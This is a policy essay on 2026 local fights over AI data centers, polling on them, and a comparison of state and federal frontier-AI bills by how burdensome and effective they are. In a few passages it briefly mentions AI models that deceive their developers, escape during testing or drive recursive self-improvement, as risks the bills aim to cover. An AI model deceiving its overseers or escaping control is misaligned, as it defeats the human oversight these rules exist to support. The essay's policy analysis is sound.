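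This is the kind of spillover that Cowen and others warned about, although it came from local fights over buildings rather than from warnings about extinction. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, which rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

States have moved more slowly than towns. In the spring at least 11 states were considering a pause on new data centers, and Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) predicted that Maine's bill would be the first to become law. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation. All seven local moratoriums and pauses on November's ballots were in Maine. South Dakota chose to let local governments regulate or ban data centers, roughly the opposite of what California did when it took power over apartments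 away from cities.

Texas may go furthest in restricting data centers. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on a moratorium that would last until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the winning candidates for governor in Ohio and Georgia also took tough positions on data centers.

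### How opposition depends on the question

In polls, fewer people oppose data centers that are farther away. A Stockton University poll found New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 percent on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town, according to Lundry. Homeowners who want more housing somewhere else answer in much the same way.

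In March Gallup (2026) asked 1,000 adults whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. Seventy-one percent were opposed and 27 percent were in favor. Fewer respondents, 53 percent, opposed a local nuclear plant, which abundance advocates have spent years defending. In June the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) put nearly the same question to about 3,200 people, and 65 percent were opposed. The New Republic had cited an earlier poll that found 37 percent in favor of data centers and 28 percent opposed. Its wording may explain part of the difference, but opposition also seems to have grown, since the NBC and CBS exit polls both found that 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community.

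Wording also changes how important the issue looks. In a late October survey paid for by OpenAI, TrueDot randomly split its sample in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33 percent said they had. The NBC exit poll's finding that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor may therefore overstate their importance. In the TrueDot survey, only 3 percent named data centers as their most important issue. OpenAI has an interest in a low number, but its funding can't easily explain a gap between two randomly chosen halves of the same sample.

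### Bills, water and AI itself

Relatively few opponents of data centers say AI itself is their main reason. TrueDot found that 23 percent of voters worried most about higher electricity bills, 15 percent about harm from AI, 15 percent about strain on the power grid, and 13 percent about water use.

When Gallup let opponents answer in their own words, the order of concerns changed. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that half mentioned the use of resources, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned economic costs such as higher bills, and another fifth mentioned the local quality of life. Most of the remaining answers were about AI. In the University of Virginia survey, opponents in both parties used the words "water" and "power" most.

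James Pethokoukis, a conservative writer who criticizes bans on superintelligence, describes ordinary opposition to data centers as "prosaic rather than cinematic", a matter of power, land and water, in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier* (2026). Polls mostly support this description. He also says that professional activists use data centers as a convenient way to attack AI, but a poll of the public can't test that.

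The concern about bills is reasonable, though a new data center doesn't always raise them. It increases a utility's costs, but it also gives the utility another large customer to share them. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on power lines and plants and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so each one has to bring in 10 cents. A data center then buys another 2 billion. These numbers are invented and leave out fuel:

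| Yearly cost of new equipment | What happens | Average price per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | The data center stays | 9.2 cents |
| $200 million | The data center stays | 10.0 cents |
| $400 million | The data center stays | 11.7 cents |
| $400 million | The data center leaves | 14.0 cents |

Whether neighbors gain or lose depends on how much the new equipment costs, and they lose most if the company cancels after the utility has built everything. Data centers can also raise wholesale electricity prices when demand grows faster than new plants can open. In a University of Houston poll, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bill, though the poll did not measure actual changes in bills.

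The Ratepayer Protection Act passed a House committee 52–0. It would require state regulators to consider charging new data centers of 100 megawatts or more the full cost of the equipment built to serve them, including any left unused if they cancel. Saunders (2026) points out in *AIPolitics 29* that regulators would only have to consider the charge and could reject it as long as they explained why.

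The effect on water supply depends even more on the site. Evaporative cooling uses a lot of water, while closed cooling systems use less water but usually more electricity. Residents have a much better reason to object to a data center with evaporative cooling in a dry town than to one with a closed system in a wet town, and they can't learn from a national total which kind they are getting.

Paying residents, much as Mowshowitz's plan for replacing NEPA would compensate people, might settle some of these disputes. In the University of Virginia survey, people who didn't support a local data center gave a median of $10,000 as the one-time tax rebate that would change their minds. Paying everyone in Piqua that much would cost about $200 million, or a fifth of the price of Meta's project. About 17 percent of the people surveyed already supported a local data center, so winning over half of the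 rest would bring support to nearly 60 percent. But 22 percent of the non-supporters said that they would need more than $1 million or that no amount would change their minds, and people may answer differently when the offer is real.

### Power lines carry electricity to AI too

Electricity is the hardest part of this dispute for people who support deregulation but want limits on AI. They want faster permits for power lines and power plants, but much of the new power would go to data centers. A permitting law can't easily reserve a power line for homes, and AI companies can outbid most other customers.

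Slow permitting, which some people who fear AI may be tempted to keep, also holds back new power for homes and factories. It might not slow AI very much, because a rich company can generate its own power when the grid can't supply enough, as xAI did in Southaven. The New Republic reports that more than three-quarters of the on-site power data centers are now adding comes from natural gas.

The people involved have three answers. One is to build the data centers and regulate the models. The clearest example is Scott Wiener, who pairs his frontier AI law with a plan to approve clean-powered data centers faster. The Institute for Progress comes close to this view, although it puts more weight on security than on limits. Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah and a headline speaker at the 2025 abundance conference, leans the same way on AI policy. He told CBS in September that Washington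 needs "a much bigger role", but he ruled out a moratorium. This answer fits the abundance agenda best, but every new data center creates more investors with a reason to oppose a pause later.

Another answer is to build plenty of housing and energy but limit the largest AI sites. Mowshowitz's 2023 call to register large data centers takes this approach, as do Plan A's licensing of data centers and Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed eight-chip threshold. These proposals would mainly control what happens inside a data center, so their supporters could welcome a new power line next to it. Enforcing them would require inspectors who understand computing and, eventually, cooperation from other countries.

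The remaining answer is a moratorium on new data centers, which Hinojosa supports and Maine's legislature passed. Neither she nor the legislature belongs to the small group that campaigns for both abundance and limits on AI. Hinojosa's moratorium would end once Texas passed its laws on water, power, air and property, and companies could then resume building even if superintelligence were no safer.

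### What a limit on buildings would miss

A moratorium on data centers restricts much more than AI research, because these buildings also store medical records and run online shops, banks and the chatbots people already use. But it doesn't stop developers from training models in the data centers they already have, or from building new ones in another state or country.

| Rule | Training in existing data centers | Training abroad | Ordinary computing |
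|---|---|---|---|
| One state's moratorium on new data centers | Not covered | Not covered | New sites blocked |
| National rule on releasing frontier models | Covered before release | Covered if the developer wants American users | Mostly unaffected |
| International licensing of AI chips | Covered | Covered in countries that join | Mostly unaffected |

A rule that covers only the release of AI models would still let a company train a dangerous model and use it internally, where recursive self-improvement would probably begin. Some proposals therefore cover training as well as release.

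Limits based on electricity don't reliably separate giant AI sites from ordinary ones. A site below the 25-megawatt threshold in Ohio's bans could still train a very large model. A leading chip from 2022 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A 25-megawatt site could run about 18,000 of these chips and reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in Mowshowitz's proposal and in Wiener's vetoed bill, in a little over five months. Newer chips would be faster. Meta's planned site in Piqua, at up to 1,400 megawatts, could do the same work with the 2022 chips in about three days.

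Large data centers still matter because they let a company run many more experiments and many more copies of a finished model. But a town's ban mostly changes where the work happens and how long it takes.

Supporters of the AI exception and opponents of data centers may struggle to stay allied. Gage describes a faction of "AI populists", with money from teachers' unions and tech workers, who think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. Many of them could accept a data center whose owner paid its power costs and was accountable to the public. Someone who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone would still object to the AI being trained there, but would have no reason to oppose a similar data center that ran payroll software.

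## Whether AI bills repeat the faults of housing and environmental rules

People who object to the AI in a data center, rather than to the building, need a law about models. That law could easily have the same faults as the ones abundance writers want to repeal. Their complaints about housing and environmental rules suggest five questions to ask about any AI bill: how many people can block a project, whether anyone has to decide by a deadline, whether outsiders can sue to cause delay, how many people the rule covers, and whether it requires results or paperwork.

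### Where the five tests come from

The number of people who can refuse a project matters because the chances of getting each consent multiply. If a project needs ten consents and has a 95 percent chance of getting each one, it has about a 60 percent chance of getting them all, assuming the decisions are independent.

Without a deadline, an official can block a project by doing nothing. NEPA, the federal environmental review law, set no time limit for a full environmental impact statement until 2023, when Congress added a two-year limit that agencies can extend.

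Lawsuits add delay after a project is approved. Opponents of a federal approval usually have six years to challenge the environmental review, and a lender may not want to wait that long to find out whether the permit is valid.

A clumsy rule does more harm when more people have to follow it. Zoning affects nearly everyone who wants to add a home to a city lot. NEPA applies to tens of thousands of federal decisions a year, though agencies clear most of them quickly under standing exemptions.

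NEPA also requires agencies to document environmental damage but not to prevent it. The Supreme Court explained in 1989 that the law forbids uninformed decisions rather than unwise ones, so an agency can approve a dam that will harm the environment if it properly describes the harm.

These tests measure only how burdensome a rule is. A law that required nothing would do very well on most of them, so a good score doesn't show that an AI law would prevent a catastrophe.

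### How the laws and bills compare

| Law or bill | Who can block a release | Deadline for deciding | Suits by outsiders to delay | Who is covered | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | No decision to wait for | No approval to challenge | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Mostly paperwork |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | No decision to wait for | No approval to challenge | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Mostly paperwork |
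| Illinois's SB 315 | Nobody | No decision to wait for | No approval to challenge | Large frontier developers | Paperwork, plus yearly audits from 2028 |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Release needs no prior approval | No approval to challenge | Frontier developers | Outside assessment, no binding federal standards |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Essential, since release waits for approval | Possible unless Congress limits appeals | Developers of advanced models | Approval, with outside assessment |
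| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary | Matters for tests before use | Suits over harm | Frontier developers | Government safety standards |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A judge, if the government proves its case | The court's timetable | The government has to sue | Frontier developers | Outside evaluation |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, in advance | No end date | No approval to challenge | Anyone building superintelligence or a listed precursor | A result |

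The three state laws compare well with housing and environmental rules mainly because they don't require anyone's approval. After SB 1047, Wiener turned from liability to transparency, as part of a shift in several states that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed while the newer bills were pending. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a wider consensus on published safety plans. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and allows 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

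The state laws are weakest at ensuring good results, because a company can publish a careful account of a dangerous model, much as an agency can publish a careful account of a bad dam. But their paperwork should be less burdensome than NEPA's. Environmental statements grow long partly because agencies expect opponents to sue over omissions. In California, only the attorney general can enforce the publication rules, so a developer has less reason to write a long document in case of a lawsuit.

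Congress has moved toward stronger rules. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft could have overridden several state laws, including three on frontier developers. Seven weeks later the two representatives introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, praised the speed.

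The July version would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model, but the Secretary would then have had to justify the order at a hearing. Challenges would have gone to one federal court, and officials would have had 180 days to write many of the rules. On these points, the bill was better drafted than most zoning codes. Trahan released a summary of a revised version in November. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

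*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced on December 3, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

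Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, so the draft comes closer than any of the state laws to requiring results. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. This would let victims seek compensation, as Mowshowitz proposed for construction, without allowing outsiders to delay a release.

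The SAFE AI Act draft also allows regulators to limit how fast a company's models improve and to require a set level of human oversight, which in effect would let them forbid fully automated AI research. None of the other bills targets recursive self-improvement so directly. Abundance writers often complain that government can't act quickly, and most of the draft's safety measures would take 18 months to start, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

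None of the three federal proposals overrides stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs of California calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, also wants to leave states room for their own safeguards.

A federal floor is harmless to AI developers while states only ask for disclosure. But if five states each required approval before release, a developer would need six approvals, counting the federal one. Housing reformers have spent years moving decisions from cities to states to avoid this problem. They would probably want Congress to let states add disclosure duties but give only one federal agency the power to block a model. Safety groups would resist, because if that agency were weak, no state could block a model in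 its place.

### Releasing one model under two laws

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to sell access to it in California.

Under SB 53, the company must already have published a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also post a report by release day that covers the model's intended uses and restrictions and summarizes its risk assessments. Then it can release the model. If something goes seriously wrong afterward, it must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services.

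Nobody can use SB 53 to stop the release, but the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for example if the company breaks its own framework. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 18 hours. SB 53 does little to hinder AI developers, partly because it requires so little of them.

The MONITOR Act would also involve an independent verification organization, a private body that evaluates models, and would require the company to wait for the government's approval before releasing a model. The regulator could stop the release by refusing approval, and a slow evaluator or an understaffed regulator could delay it.

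Outsiders might also cause delay, since people injured by a federal agency's decision can usually challenge it in court. Many private projects fall under NEPA because they need a federal permit, so an opponent could argue that approving a model requires an environmental review. That argument might well fail, but Congress could remove the doubt by exempting model approvals from NEPA, and it could also limit who may appeal.

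Staffing matters even more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examines a plan OpenAI published in June, counts roughly five frontier developers. It argues that testing before release works only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing center, can keep up. If each developer released four models a year and each review took one team six weeks, the 20 models would need 120 weeks of work, or a little over two teams working all year. A single team would finish fewer than nine reviews, and a model submitted at the end of the year would wait more than another year for its review to start.

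OpenAI's plan avoids this problem by letting a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline. Housing reformers like such rules because they penalize the city, rather than the builder, when the city stalls. But the same rule could allow the release of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, just because the government had a backlog. Congress could limit automatic approval to models no more capable than ones already on sale, and require a named official to decide the other late cases.

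The MONITOR Act looks less radical given what the government already does. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of trusted partners. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says this formalized government approval of public releases. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would write the administration's current approach into law.

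An informal approval system does badly on the tests because a company can't look up the standard, the deadline or the route of appeal. Someone who opposes permits may still prefer a written one to a phone call from an official. This argument fails if the next administration would stop making such calls, because MONITOR would then make a temporary veto point permanent.

### Who has to go to court

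In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The July FRONTIER Act instead put the suspension before the hearing.

Requiring the government to prove its case protects AI developers from overcautious officials. If the same rule applied to apartments, far fewer projects would fail in review. But the rule also keeps a dangerous model available during the legal dispute, and evidence that a risk is imminent may emerge very late.

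Suppose suspending a model for a month costs the public $1 billion, and leaving a dangerous one available for that long costs $100 billion. Suspending the model before going to court is then cheaper if more than one alarm in a hundred is real. For an ordinary building, a month's delay may cost more than the likely harm, in which case going to court first is cheaper. An abundance advocate can therefore consistently support emergency orders for AI and oppose them for apartments, provided officials have to defend the orders quickly.

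### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to benefit the firms that lawmakers wanted to restrain. In AI, it could produce either rules that small rivals can't afford to follow or rules too weak to restrain the largest companies.

Two recent proposals suggest that weak rules are now a more immediate danger than expensive ones. The June 2026 plan has a test that cannot block a release. Anthropic's leaked bill required no license for evaluators and would have overridden some state laws, though the company said that wording wasn't precise enough and promised to rewrite it. People who fear expensive rules can still point out that OpenAI called for licensing powerful models in 2023, when it was already ahead.

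Groups outside the industry are asking for more than the companies offer. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate asking for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. Consumer Reports has no AI model to protect from competition, so it's hard to dismiss the whole demand as an attempt to shut out startups.

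Companies can also capture their auditors. Under the June draft, large developers would have hired and paid licensed private verifiers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) defends this by arguing that private organizations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They may be, but the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgage securities before the 2008 crash were also private firms, paid by the companies whose products they rated. With only about five large customers, a strict verifier could lose much of its business by annoying one of them.

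The July FRONTIER Act included licenses, conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly check on verifiers' independence to prevent this, but nearly all of these depended on one office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the under secretary who must write the rules for safety frameworks, verifiers and their reports. Frazier warned about this kind of gap when he argued that governments create procedures they can't staff.

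Government evaluators, as in the draft SAFE AI Act, wouldn't depend on the companies for fees. They might still adopt the views of the people around them, or hope to work at the companies later. But five companies are few enough for the government to test directly, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a new private industry to do it.

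Detailed technical standards can also favor incumbents, which have the staff to help write them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* prefers verifiers who judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, similarly warned in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Giving verifiers this discretion lets them keep up with the technology, but it leaves the public relying heavily on their judgment. It might be better for the government to set the required result, such as an AI refusing to give useful help with biological weapons, and for verifiers to choose the tests.

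### Whether narrow rules stay narrow

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently outlaw superintelligence. It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would cover AI that people already use, because it also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits.

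A defender could reply that the law has to cover precursors, because a ban that applied only after someone had built superintelligence would come too late. That is a good reason to restrict some systems early, but it doesn't justify a list that includes ordinary products. If Reason is right about the list, the bill goes well beyond "build everything except superintelligence", and supporters of that slogan should want a narrower bill.

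Reason also argues that safety rules make AI more concentrated and less transparent. Fixed compliance costs could make the industry more concentrated. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $50 million in revenue spends 20% of it on compliance, while a company with $20 billion spends 0.05%.

How much AI rules burden smaller companies depends on which developers they cover. California and New York apply their heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The federal June draft excluded anyone below $50 million from its definition of a frontier developer, but the state laws set no minimum for their lighter duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A startup that uses someone else's model would have no duties under these rules, though it might pay more if compliance costs or reduced competition raised the model's price.

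The claim about transparency fits some rules much better than others. SB 53 forces companies to publish information they could otherwise keep private. Requiring approval before release could reduce transparency, because a company might avoid scrutiny by keeping its best model for its own researchers. Requiring testing before internal use, as in the SAFE AI Act draft, would prevent this, but evaluators would then need access to work the company considers secret.

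In 2024 the economist Samuel Hammond argued that someone can dislike most AI regulation and still favor oversight of the few companies developing the most advanced AI. Rules based on how people use AI can spread to every employer, hospital and bank, even if they may sound friendlier to business. Governor Newsom took the opposite view when he vetoed SB 1047 because it applied to models based on their size instead of their use.

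Hammond has the better argument on coverage, because five developers are easier to supervise than five million users, and most businesses would never have to deal with the regulator. Rules about use can still address harms that depend on the setting, such as discrimination in hiring, but they do much less about a model that escapes during testing, before it has ordinary users.

### Why compute thresholds age

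Narrow oversight needs a way to identify the few models that matter. California's law sets a training threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. The July FRONTIER Act used the same threshold and counted both the original training run and any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company can estimate its total before training starts, and an inspector can check that total without arguing about how intelligent the model is.

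A fixed computing threshold works less well as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, after three years a company can match a model that once took 10^26 operations with less than 4 percent as many. And as chips get cheaper, companies nowhere near the frontier can eventually afford a training run of 10^26 operations, so the threshold starts to cover them too.

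On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that covered only models trained with more than that would have missed some of the most capable AI in the world.

A threshold for companies works better than one for individual models. The July FRONTIER Act defined a frontier developer as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the threshold. Congress could apply the rules to every powerful model from such a company, including its smaller ones. That would still miss a new company that had found a much more efficient method but had never trained a large model.

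Revenue limits have a similar gap, because a startup with billions from investors may have no sales. Tests of what a model can do are closest to the danger, but nobody can know whether the rule applies until the model has been trained and tested. The best available approach is probably to use computing power or research spending to decide whom to test, and the test results to decide who faces strict rules. SB 53 requires state officials to review its definitions every year. Hammond himself described compute thresholds as a temporary measure, and the current evidence supports little more than that.

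### Which restrictions pass

Requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents easily pass four of the tests. They fail the test on results, but they cost little, and regulators can learn from incident reports what results to ask for. The usefulness of those reports depends heavily on what counts as an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws include models that deceive their developers but often require actual harm, while the federal June draft didn't require harm but left out deception. A sensible definition would cover both near misses and deception.

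Outside audits also avoid the faults of housing and environmental rules if the auditor can report a problem but cannot delay a release. The difficult part is keeping the auditor independent.

Requiring approval before an AI model is released avoids the faults of housing and environmental rules only if the law is carefully drafted. It needs one decision-maker, a published standard, enough staff to meet a deadline, and appeals that outsiders can't use to stall. Even then, review delays a model's benefits, but people don't have to believe in extinction to accept that. Suppose a model would bring the public $1 billion in benefits each month. A two-month review would cost $2 billion, which is worth paying if it lowers the chance of a $200 billion disaster by more than one percentage point. A major cyberattack or an engineered disease could do that much damage without superintelligence.

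A pause or a ban can't pass in the same way, because its purpose is to stop people. A city that forbade all new apartments until someone solved traffic would be doing what YIMBYs oppose. Only the size of the danger can justify a similar pause or ban on AI, and supporters should say so rather than present it as another modest safety rule. The draft SAFE AI Act's limits on the pace of improvement need some of the same justification, although regulators could apply them to automated research and exempt ordinary products.

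One advantage of a ban over licensing is that a clear prohibition leaves officials little room to play favorites or stall. But superintelligence is hard to define, so the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would probably have to decide which systems the ban covered. A company that wanted to build a system just short of superintelligence would then be asking for permission, and Congress would need to set a deadline and a route of appeal for that decision too.
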